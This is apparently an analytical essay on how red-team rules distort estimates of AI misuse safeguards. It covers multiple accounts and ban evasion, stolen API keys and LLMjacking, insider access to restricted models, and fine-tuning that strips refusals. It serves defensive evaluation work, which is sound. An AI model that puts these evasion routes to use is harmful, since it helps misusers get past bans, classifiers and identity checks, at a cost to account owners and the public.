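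The example also shows why the assessor needs to judge rules together. If the assessor had assumed that the attacker keeps to one account, the search would have ended after 25 blocked requests, and the ban on scripts would have seemed to remove no path that either attacker would take.

The answer about testing elsewhere is the easiest for a developer to change. The AI Security Institute lists automated robustness tests that use AI techniques among the kinds of evidence a developer can gather. If the developer's own staff run a scripted attack on the same model and filters, with a budget like the criminal group's, the ban on outside testers can stay and the result needs no correction for it.

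### What NIST advises when testers fall short

NIST's guidelines deal with the same problem from the tester's side. Practice 4.1 concerns tests of what a model can do. If evaluators put in less effort or fewer resources than a threat actor could, they should account for the gap when they interpret the result.

For attacks on safeguards, Practice 4.2 goes further. NIST recommends that developers compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor, and give the team adequate resources where possible. If a gap remains, developers can make the testers' job easier, such as by giving them more access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. Testers should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and developers should try to remove legal and institutional obstacles.

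Suppose a model has one filter on questions and another on answers, and testers have too little time to defeat both. The developer could divide the task by having half of them attack the question filter with the answer filter switched off, while the other half do the reverse. Adding the two groups' hours gives a rough estimate of the time needed to defeat both filters. The estimate may be too low, since a trick that disguises the question may not combine with one that disguises the answer.

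More access can make up for testers having less time or expertise than a real misuser, because the testers are still working on the path the misuser would take. It is harder to make up for a rule that forbids a method altogether. If testers can't use scripts, for example, telling them which filter blocked a request speeds up their manual work, but it doesn't reveal how many random variations it would take to get through.

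NIST also recommends that developers consider each level of access a threat actor might have, from a limited API to the code and parameters, and find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. That level helps identify which threat actors matter. If testers succeed with an ordinary account, novices are a concern, but if they need the parameters, the question is who could steal them.

Giving testers more access also creates security risks. Hurel and colleagues, who write for the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation, including model theft and the compromise of an evaluator's credentials. Google supported the project. They group the risks by how deep the access goes and how sophisticated the attacker is. A developer that follows NIST's advice and gives testers deeper access therefore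 also has to protect the testers.

NIST acknowledges that an organization may be unable to reproduce a malicious actor's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that realistic imitation can be too dangerous or unethical. In these cases it accepts proxy tasks if they are at least as easy as causing the real harm. It also suggests recording each team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, which is most of what an assessor needs to compare testers with a misuser's profile.

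The guidelines are voluntary and may never become final, so they are useful as advice but not as a settled standard. NIST released this second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. A year later, the page announcing the release, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, still presented it as a draft. NIST had meanwhile moved on to other documents in the series, including a draft on benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that wrote the draft, has also changed its focus. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

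### What testers should be free to do

Clymer and colleagues approach the problem by starting from the attacker's freedoms. An appendix spells out what testers need in order to match a novice:

- Testers may submit any input. They can paraphrase a forbidden question, split it into parts, or add text before and after it.
- They may assemble an answer from pieces of many conversations.
- They may use anything a novice could, including the internet, other AI models, research papers, social media, black markets, crowd-work platforms and a cash budget.
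- They should have at least as much access to the model and its safeguards as a novice, and at least as much information about them.

Rule writers can use this list as a checklist, and any rule that removes one of these freedoms should go through the four questions. The requirement of a single prompt from a clean chat in the OpenAI terms for GPT-5.5 is one such rule.

Clymer and colleagues write that testers can do anything a novice can, but this permission is not complete. Elsewhere they leave illegal ways around the identity checks to expert judgement. They also do not mention automated querying. "Any input" covers what a tester sends, not how often or by what means. They limit how often testers may submit answers for grading, with one version allowing a submission every five minutes, but a script could send the model thousands of requests between submissions.

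The appendix also covers motivation, which a comparison of hours and money leaves out. Contractors may lose interest, or go easy on a developer whose shares they own. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for results, drop those who do much worse than the others, and keep anyone with a stake in the release off the team.

### The danger of crying wolf

Test terms can be too generous to testers. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many cautious choices risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies for no good reason. The effects of these choices multiply. Suppose a real novice would need 400 hours, and a developer makes four generous choices that each halve the testers' time, such as free choice of questions and instant scoring. The testers would then need only 25 hours. A developer that requires at least 100 hours would hold back a model that actually exceeds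 the requirement fourfold, or tighten its filters until they refuse more harmless requests.

The objection is reasonable, and Clymer and colleagues suggest ways to remove some of the caution. Testers could receive the questions in the order a real project would need them. The developer could also penalize wrong submissions heavily, since a novice who acts on bad information loses time. This works only if the testers don't already know the answers, which is hard to guarantee in a long-running programme that reuses its questions.

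The four questions also stop an assessor from adding a correction for every forbidden act. In the example above, the ban on scripts needs a correction for the criminal group but not for the novice. A developer that corrected for it in both cases, on top of four generous choices, would add to the problem that Clymer and colleagues describe.

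## One account and no evasion of bans

Developers recognize sanctioned testers by their registered accounts, which is a good reason to limit each tester to one. A real misuser can open several, so whether the one-account rule hides an attack path depends on what the developer does to the accounts of users it catches breaking the rules, and on how hard it is for a banned user to return.

### How bans protect a model

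After a filter blocks a harmful request, the user can keep trying until the account is banned. In the deployment that Clymer and colleagues describe, each blocked request counts as a flag against the account, and enough flags lead to a ban. To continue, the user has to return under another identity.

Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a thousand, at random, and the developer bans an account at its tenth flag. A user with one account gets ten attempts and has about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds. With a hundred accounts, the user gets 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance. The filter is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of accounts, which is limited by identity checks.

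Identity checks make a new account hard to open, and Clymer and colleagues expect that a banned novice who tries will also make the developer suspicious. Developers can apply such checks at sign-up or later. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's systems can require proof of identity when they detect signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Under a scheme like that, the first account may be very easy to open, with the difficulty starting once a user has attracted notice.

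Checks can also differ by account type. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. A misuser will look for the easiest way in, so an estimate of how much a ban hinders misusers should cover every type of account that can reach the model, but testers usually hold only one.

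Bans also often come late. Anthropic lists offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they have happened, among its safeguards for Fable 5. If a ban follows such a review, the user has already received the answers.

### Holding testers to one account and exempting them from bans

A developer may hold a tester to one traceable account, and it may also promise not to ban that account. People tend to treat the two as one arrangement, because both concern accounts and often apply to the same person, but they bias the result in opposite directions. The invented filter above shows how:

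| Who is trying | Attempts available | Chance of at least one answer | Accounts to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester with one account, bans enforced | 10 | 1% | None |
| Tester with one account, exempt from bans | 1,000, if the tester keeps going | 63% | None |
| Misuser who can't return after a ban | 10 | 1% | None |
| Misuser who can obtain a hundred accounts | 1,000 | 63% | 99 |

When the developer enforces bans during a test, the one-account rule restricts the tester, who almost always fails. That result is fair for a misuser who can't return after a ban, but it makes the safeguards look far stronger than they are against a misuser with a hundred accounts.

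A tester who is exempt from bans succeeds as often as the misuser with a hundred accounts but doesn't have to replace 99 banned ones, so the measured evasion effort is too low. The error is larger for the misuser who can't return after a ban, because he would have had to stop after ten attempts.

Once a tester is exempt from bans, the one-account rule matters much less, because flags no longer end the work. It can still limit testing if the service caps daily messages per account. An assessor who marks "one account" in the terms as a restriction without checking whether bans applied may get the direction of the bias wrong.

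The account rules matter for techniques that fail many times before they work, or that work but keep triggering alarms. They don't affect the result when a tester finds a jailbreak that the filters never detect, because he would have succeeded with or without bans and with any number of accounts.

The rules also affect which techniques testers look for. Exempt testers lose nothing when they are flagged, so they have no reason to prefer quiet methods and may report noisy ones that few misusers could use without being banned. A tester who could lose his only account will probably be too careful and try fewer ideas than a misuser with accounts to spare.

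The current bounty terms of Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover either point, so an outsider can't tell in which direction their results are biased. An assessor who can question the developer should ask separately whether testers may open another account and whether the developer bans testers.

### What misusers do with accounts

The one-account rule restricts testers only if real misusers would break it, and the threat reports that AI companies publish contain evidence that some do. The largest figures in these reports come from distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude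 in China, so the companies used commercial proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The campaigns continued after that announcement. In September Anthropic published figures for individual companies. The last column below is calculated by division, which treats every account as having an equal share.

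| Campaign, as Anthropic attributes it | Fraudulent accounts | Traffic | Traffic per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, announced in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million exchanges | About 670 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 requests | About 270 |
| Moonshot, a ten-day period | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests | About 55 |
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges | About 850 in a day |
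| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | About 770,000 exchanges | About 2,800 |

Moonshot's accounts averaged five or six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary customers send. The 339 participants in Anthropic's February 2025 public challenge averaged almost 900 chats each within a week. A network like Moonshot's would have spread one participant's chats over about sixteen accounts.

These cases show that large networks of accounts exist and survive bans, but they are weak evidence about someone who wants help with a weapon. Distillers need millions of answers, most of them individually harmless, and that volume alone requires many accounts. Someone who needs fifty dangerous answers could manage with far fewer accounts. The distillers are also companies with large budgets, so they are more like the state than the novice in the earlier attacker profiles.

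Other cases come closer to the misuse that safeguards are meant to prevent. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned every associated account, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm, and the operator was running a service for customers, which is more than a lone novice would do. Still, the case shows how quickly one banned operator returned, in the field that worries developers most.

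In another biology case, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared one account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. When customers share an account, a rule that counts flags per account mixes one customer's suspicious requests with everyone else's harmless ones, and a ban cuts off all of them.

Fraudsters do the same. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake personas on more than twenty dating apps, and Anthropic banned what it called a fleet of throwaway organizations, meaning customer accounts registered to firms. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals and state-backed groups pooling accounts and replacing them automatically. Google observed that one China-linked group tried to do this in a way that would protect its work from bans, and that another combined accounts at several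 AI companies. Bans don't always end a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that was probably Russian.

The best evidence about a small operator is OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (June 2025). It describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation, about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. No account would have gathered many flags, but OpenAI detected the activity through its wider monitoring for cyber abuse and banned all the accounts at what looked like an early stage.

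That outcome suggests that counting ten flags per account is too simple, because it assumes that accounts fail one at a time. Developers also look for links between accounts. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's traffic, and it now tries to attribute a whole network to one organization before acting, instead of banning accounts one by one. A misuser with a hundred accounts might therefore lose them together, though Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after losing nearly 5,000 accounts at once.

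States, large companies and organized criminals would clearly use extra accounts or evade bans. Whether a novice would is largely unknown. The malware developer may have been working alone but knew Windows well, and none of these reports describes a beginner replacing accounts to get biological answers. That may be because few beginners try, because they give up after a ban, or because a company that bans a beginner's only account has no reason to write about it.

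### Measuring the cost of a ban separately

In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the enforcement system keeps counting flags during the main evaluation, but a tester who would have been banned loses time instead of the account. Because testers earn more for a better score, they still have a reason to avoid flags. The general reason for such arrangements, according to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, is that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer tests some separately and then combines the results.

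The size of the penalty comes from the separate ban evaluation. The developer takes the time a second team needs to get past the identity checks, has experts adjust it for illegal strategies, and adds the result to a tester's curve each time that tester would have been banned.

Clymer and colleagues want the ban team to meet the same standards of skill, pay and independence as the main team. They say the work needs to be done only once for a given set of identity checks, and that existing studies may already provide the answer.

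It would be safer for the developer to run the ban evaluation first and announce the penalty before testing starts. A tester can weigh a fast, noisy technique against a slow, quiet one only if he knows the penalty for a ban. If the developer works it out only after testing, testers will have to guess, and some will spend hours on the wrong kind of technique.

The scheme also depends on silent enforcement behaving like real enforcement. That is easy for automatic bans at a fixed threshold, but harder for bans that follow a human review, which might come an hour or a week after the offence. Linked accounts are another difficulty, because a developer who recognizes a returning user may ban his second account after fewer flags than his first. A main evaluation that treats every new account as a fresh start would miss this and underestimate the effort required.

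Clymer and colleagues assume in their risk model that the assistant affects danger only through the time an attempt takes, which leaves out fear. A novice who reads a warning that staff may report him to the police might stop altogether, whereas the evaluation counts only the hours he loses. This error is tolerable in a safety argument because it makes the estimate more cautious. But a developer that relies heavily on warnings and reports to the authorities will get little credit for them.

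### How far to trust the estimate for illegal strategies

The experts' adjustment is the weakest part of the procedure. Its only support in the finished safety case is the statement that "expert assessment adjusts for illegal strategies". The time penalty is supposed to reflect the attacker's easiest way back, which is likely to be illegal where identity checks work well. The ban team's measurement would then be only an upper limit, and the number used in the result would come from the experts' opinion.

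Experts have little data for calibrating that opinion. Threat reports give numbers of accounts and sometimes the delay before a banned user returned, but a return "within days" may have taken one hour of work or fifty. The operator may also have had spare accounts ready and done most of the work before the ban. If a reseller replaces lost accounts, the customer does none of this work, so the right figure for them may be a subscription price and zero hours. An operator could also take over somebody else's account, which takes time or money of its own.

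The estimate can also go out of date while the identity checks stay the same. According to SecurityBrief, a trade news site, a Google report found that underground prices for logins to AI services had more than doubled this year. Rising prices would make an old estimate too low, and better automation by criminals could make it too high. Clymer and colleagues suggest that one evaluation per set of checks is enough, which looks optimistic for this estimate.

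How much this weakness matters depends on the number of would-be bans in the main evaluation. If testers found a technique that triggered none, the time needed to replace an account is irrelevant. If they triggered several hundred, even a low estimate of one hour each adds several hundred hours, and the experts could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the decision. The experts' estimate decides the result at intermediate counts, such as five or twenty bans, when a novice might or might not find the extra work worthwhile.

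Developers could test the experts' figure against their own enforcement records, which show how soon some banned users came back. If experts expect a replacement to take two weeks but the records show many users returning the next day, their estimate is too long. Records of slower returns than the experts expect are weaker evidence against them, because developers may not have noticed users who returned by a better route. It would also help to ask several experts separately and publish the range of their answers, so that readers can see how much of the result is guesswork.

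### Reading a result from exempt accounts

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack developed at the UK AI Security Institute beat both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. The attack drew many flags, but the accounts used were exempt from bans. According to the paper, repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned, the attack took months of research and development, and Anthropic built its classifiers to resist less skilled people.

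This result is strong evidence that the classifiers alone don't stop a skilled team, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete attack path, because the exemption removed the bans that the flags would have triggered. Whether bans would have stopped the attack depends on how many accounts the attacker can obtain and whether the developer connects them, and the study didn't set out to measure either. Davies and colleagues recommend adding monitoring across many interactions, a part of the defence that the exemption left untested.

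The timing of the flags also matters. If a technique raises alarms only while someone is searching for it, bans make it harder to discover but may do little against people who receive it ready-made. If it raises alarms every time, bans hinder everyone who uses it. A developer that exempts testers from bans should therefore still record flags and would-be bans, and publish their numbers alongside the testing hours, with separate counts for finding a technique and for using it.

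## No stolen credentials or borrowed access

A misuser who gets in through someone else's account doesn't have to open an account, pass an identity check or replace the account after a ban. Rules of engagement usually forbid testers to use stolen API keys (secret codes that let a program call a hosted model and charge the usage to the key's owner), take over another user's account, buy resold access, or get help from an insider at the developer or one of its customers. Anthropic's security bounty, for example, bars any attack that would compromise an account other than the tester's own.

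A developer can waive many of its own rules for a trusted tester, but not the ban on stolen keys, because it can't consent on behalf of the customer who owns the key and pays for its use. Using a stolen key also carries considerable legal risk. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed against a group accused of using stolen keys, relies on US federal laws on computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering, and on Virginia law against trespass and interference with contracts. A developer's promise not to sue would not stop the customer from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Buying a stolen key from a reseller would also pay the thief.

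So the rule has to stay, and the assessor has to work out what it hides.

### What a borrowed account changes

The classifiers screen messages sent with an ordinary stolen key just as they screen the owner's, so a thief still needs a jailbreak, and red-team results on the classifiers still apply. According to Microsoft, the defendants needed circumvention software as well as stolen keys.

The biggest change is that a seller can take over the work of replacing banned accounts. In the earlier example, that work explained most of the gap between the misuser's 200 hours and the exempt tester's 80. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that some sellers of stolen AI access promise free replacement credentials if the developer blocks the first ones. Their customers lose only the time it takes to get the new login, so the misuser's real total could be close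 to 80 hours plus the time needed to find a seller.

The developer also sees the account owner's identity instead of the misuser's. Its warnings go to the owner, and a report to the police would also point to the owner, at least at first. The owner is usually a business that has done nothing wrong, which may make the developer slower to cut it off. The misuser can still be traced, though, as Microsoft's investigation shows.

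Finally, the misuser benefits from the owner's standing. A long record of ordinary use might make a few odd requests look less suspicious, though nobody seems to have measured this. Some accounts offer a more definite advantage because the developer has deliberately loosened their safeguards.

### Vetted customers as targets

Developers now offer some models with different levels of protection for different customers. Anthropic still pairs each guarded Fable model with a less guarded Mythos version, and vetted organizations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI began a programme in February 2026 with identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organizations. That programme's successor, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. The main arrangements in late November 2026 were as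 follows.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval brings | Protection against misuse of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 30-day retention of Mythos data for safety monitoring, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Advanced capabilities, including access to Mythos 5.2 | Same retention rule for Mythos |
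| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna; on GPT-6 Astra only if the organization also has Red | Individuals need an identity check and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Companies | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from registered network addresses |

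OpenAI disables password sign-in for individuals who set up the required account security, so a stolen password alone is useless. OpenAI says that the reduced refusals stay off until the customer turns them on, and that some safeguards remain even in the Red tier. These measures don't stop an employee with legitimate access from lending it to someone else. OpenAI's contract forbids customers to share, resell or proxy their access, but a dishonest employee can ignore that rule.

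Anthropic lets some security customers with existing agreements against data retention keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2 until a new monitoring system is ready. An assessor should ask whether Anthropic's monitoring would detect an intruder in one of those accounts as quickly as in any other.

The risk of a stolen login also grows with the number of organizations that have access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had widened access to Mythos to more than 200 companies and governments. If each of 200 organizations had an independent 1% chance per year of losing a usable login, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With a 0.1% chance each, it would still be about 18%. The 1% and 0.1% rates are invented, but they show why vetting each customer carefully is not enough to establish that the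 whole programme is safe.

### Storm-2139 and the trade in stolen keys

The best-documented case is Microsoft's action against a group it calls Storm-2139. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI Service to make illicit content. Thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four of them in February 2025, about seven months after it noticed the abuse.

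Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and sold them (often in several price tiers), and users. The named defendants appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. It lists seven end users, four of whom allegedly made such images. The other three did not appear to have broken Microsoft's content rules.

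A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. These are one party's allegations in a civil suit, and they concern images, not weapons. But they show that people with no part in a theft can buy the stolen access and use it to get content the safeguards were meant to block.

The trade has since grown. The industry calls running AI models on a victim's account LLMjacking, the subject of *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports from that research that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. One group breaks into companies and another resells the access. One reseller charges about $60 a month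 for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A single supplier to that reseller made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. The reseller has had several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys.

Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker sent almost 200,000 requests through one compromised account in two minutes before the service slowed them down. Many of the requests seemed to come from the attacker's own customers.

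An insider appears to have played a part in the one known case involving a restricted model. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a few people in a private online forum reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and kept using it, though not for cybersecurity. The Next Web adds that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have been involved. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the vendor's systems. Nobody reported any harm, but the group got past the model's main safeguard, which was the limit on who could use it.

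### Lawful substitutes

Testers can't steal a login, but a developer can still estimate whether a stolen or borrowed one would make an attack easier by splitting the effort into two parts. Let A be the hours needed to obtain a working login, T the hours needed to get the harmful answers once inside, and O the hours needed to get them through an ordinary account. The stolen or borrowed account is the easier path when A + T < O.

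**Seeded accounts.** To measure T, the developer can create accounts with the same standing as a vetted customer's and give them to testers as if stolen. Suppose testers need 15 hours in such an account and 200 through an ordinary one. The borrowed account is then the easier route for anyone who can obtain it in less than 185 hours. The experts only have to judge whether a given attacker could do that, without estimating exactly how long the theft would take.

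A seeded account can't show how hard the theft would be. It may also mislead the developer about its monitoring, because a new account has no history to make a sudden change in behaviour stand out. Using a real login, lent by a customer who agrees in writing, would solve the monitoring problem. The staff who handle alerts shouldn't know which accounts are part of the test, or they may react faster than usual.

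**Planted keys.** The developer can also plant a key where thieves are likely to look and measure how soon someone uses it. Techzine reports that decoy AI systems run by the security company Pillar Security attracted tens of thousands of attacks. To protect the public, a planted key must either open only a harmless model or have a tight spending limit, so it reveals little about what thieves would do with a powerful model.

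To measure how quickly it detects stolen keys, the developer can have testers use a consenting customer's key and record when monitoring detects the misuse. If the testers already have all their answers by then, detection came too late. If ten such trials all end in detection within a day, the developer can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 74% of similar cases within a day (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05).

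Resellers send enormous volumes of requests, and their victims often learn of the theft from the size of the bill. Someone who needs fifty answers about a pathogen would barely change the bill. The trials should therefore include testers who send only a few requests that resemble the customer's usual work, because trials that copy the resellers would make detection look much better than it is for the misuser who matters most.

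**Security tests of key storage.** Ordinary penetration tests can show whether the developer's own systems leak credentials, but they miss the more common problem of customers leaking them. Help Net Security reports that attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, and Storm-2139 found its keys on public sites. The security bounties don't fill the gap, since Anthropic's excludes account takeovers. A developer could test customers who agree to it, or make such a test a condition of vetted access. Volunteers are probably more careful than average, so their results would make other customers look safer than they are.

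Prices for AI accounts are the most useful evidence about A, because a buyer needs money rather than skill, but they need frequent updating. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports Google's finding that the numbers of buyers and sellers of AI accounts rose sharply in 2026, and LB.ua mentions discounts of up to 97% on the official price. Some sellers may cheat by taking the money and delivering nothing, or by delivering a weaker model than advertised.

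Like the developers' threat reports, these figures leave out whatever nobody noticed. Many of them come from security companies that sell protection against theft. The prices are for ordinary subscriptions and tools. A login to a vetted programme is scarcer and may cost far more, or may not be for sale at all.

### Which attackers the rule matters for

The lone novice in the earlier attacker profiles has less than $30,000 and probably couldn't steal a key, but he could buy resold access instead. At $60 a month, $30,000 would pay for more than forty years of it. The main obstacles are finding a seller, trusting one, and being willing to deal with criminals. So for a novice, the rule mostly hides a cheap way around bans, and it matters only when the red team's result depends heavily on the time penalty for being banned.

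Vetted accounts are harder for a novice to reach, but the people who got into Mythos Preview needed a contact at a contractor more than they needed money. A university laboratory with approved access to a biology model also employs students and visitors. An assessor worried about novices should therefore consider the risk from insiders before the risk of theft.

The rule hides the most about organized criminals, who already trade in stolen keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that its seller advertises as running on stolen keys, so that the key's owner pays for the attacks. The article also reports that the security company Bitsight found skilled forum members moving towards open-weight models, where no provider can ban them. Stolen access to a hosted model is worth most to criminals when that model is much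 better than any they can download, and vetted programmes create that situation.

A state could obtain an account but often has other options. SiliconANGLE reports that Google observed suspected activity by an alleged China-linked group that ran open-weight models on victims' cloud systems, where the AI companies could not see it. The rule against stolen credentials therefore changes the estimate for a state mainly when only a hosted, restricted model can do the task. In that case, the developer should assume that a state can access at least one vetted account and use the seeded-account result to estimate the remaining protection.

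## No fine-tuning and no help from open-weight models

Some rules confine testers to one hosted model in one product. OpenAI, for example, limited its GPT-5.5 bounty to Codex Desktop. Such rules exclude two methods that don't require a stolen login. A misuser can train a model further until it stops refusing, or do the dangerous parts of a project on another model that refuses less.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, distinguishes fine-tuning that a platform offers as a service from adaptation that users do themselves. The distinction also matters for red teams. A developer controls its own fine-tuning service, so it can let testers attack it. An altered open-weight model runs outside the developer's safeguards, and testing the hosted model doesn't show what the altered one can do.

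### The developer's own fine-tuning service

In a hosted fine-tuning service, a customer uploads example questions and answers, the developer trains a private copy of a model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. Businesses do this to teach a model a specialized task. An attacker could upload examples of a model complying with dangerous requests.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, warns that fine-tuning services can override the safety training of hosted models. A few harmful examples can be enough, and an attacker can get the original model to write them. Harmless training data can also weaken refusals. A business might therefore unknowingly have a private copy that refuses less than the standard model, and anyone who borrowed the business's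 account would get fewer refusals.

The developer can still screen the uploaded examples, test the copy before releasing it to the customer, and run its usual classifiers on the copy's messages. A misuser has to get past whichever of these defenses the developer uses, so removing the refusals isn't a complete attack path. An assessor should ask which defenses apply to customers' private copies, because tests of the standard product don't show this.

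A ban on testing the developer's fine-tuning service is harder to justify than a ban on using stolen keys, because the test doesn't involve any other customer's account and the altered copy of the model stays on the developer's servers, where staff can delete it. Testers could work under an ordinary customer's limits while the developer records the hours from the first training example to the last harmful answer. They should also try training data that looks harmless, since a screen that catches blatant examples may miss it.

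Banning testers from fine-tuning hides a way for attackers to get the same help only if the developer's fine-tuning service offers a model about as capable as the one under test. If the developer offers fine-tuning only for a much weaker model, it can keep the ban without correcting the result.

### Altered open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it however they like. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure the worst that could result, studying the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't build such a model from scratch.

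They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals of those requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. To increase its biological skill, they trained it to use a web browser, gave it expert question sets, and had it look for errors that OpenAI's o3 model had planted in laboratory protocols. For computer crime, they trained it on hacking exercises.

The altered gpt-oss became very good at answering written questions about biology, but it remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols. Wallace and colleagues compared it with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio,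 the two scored about the same, and gpt-oss scored three to five points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It also did worse than o3 on hacking.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

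The study measures how much help an unguarded model can give, so its results can't go on the same scale as the hours a red team takes to evade a safeguard. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. The omission makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, which is cautious for a company deciding whether to release it. But anyone who uses the study to estimate what a misuser can get from open-weight models in general will get an answer that is too low.

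The comparison with o3 is also out of date. Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores about 152 on it, compared with 147 for o3 and 141 for gpt-oss-120b. The uncertainty ranges of Kimi K2.6 and o3 overlap, and the index doesn't measure biological misuse. Still, the scores suggest that a misuser can now download a model about as capable as o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison.

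A novice with $30,000 couldn't afford OpenAI's procedure, but he may not need to use it. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and release the result for anyone to download. Wallace and colleagues mention that "uncensored" versions of many open models were already public in 2025. Removing the refusals may also be cheap. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a second-hand source, reports that researchers did it to Kimi K2.5 with $500 of fine-tuning. Most of the budget OpenAI imagined would go on extra training in biology and hacking, so a novice would most likely use a model that no longer refuses but lacks that training. The largest models also need rented servers and some skill to run.

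Developers of open-weight models can try to make harmful fine-tuning less rewarding by removing dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of skill compared with a similar model without that cut. Tse and colleagues cite more recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better. Even those models can use dangerous information that someone supplies through a search tool.

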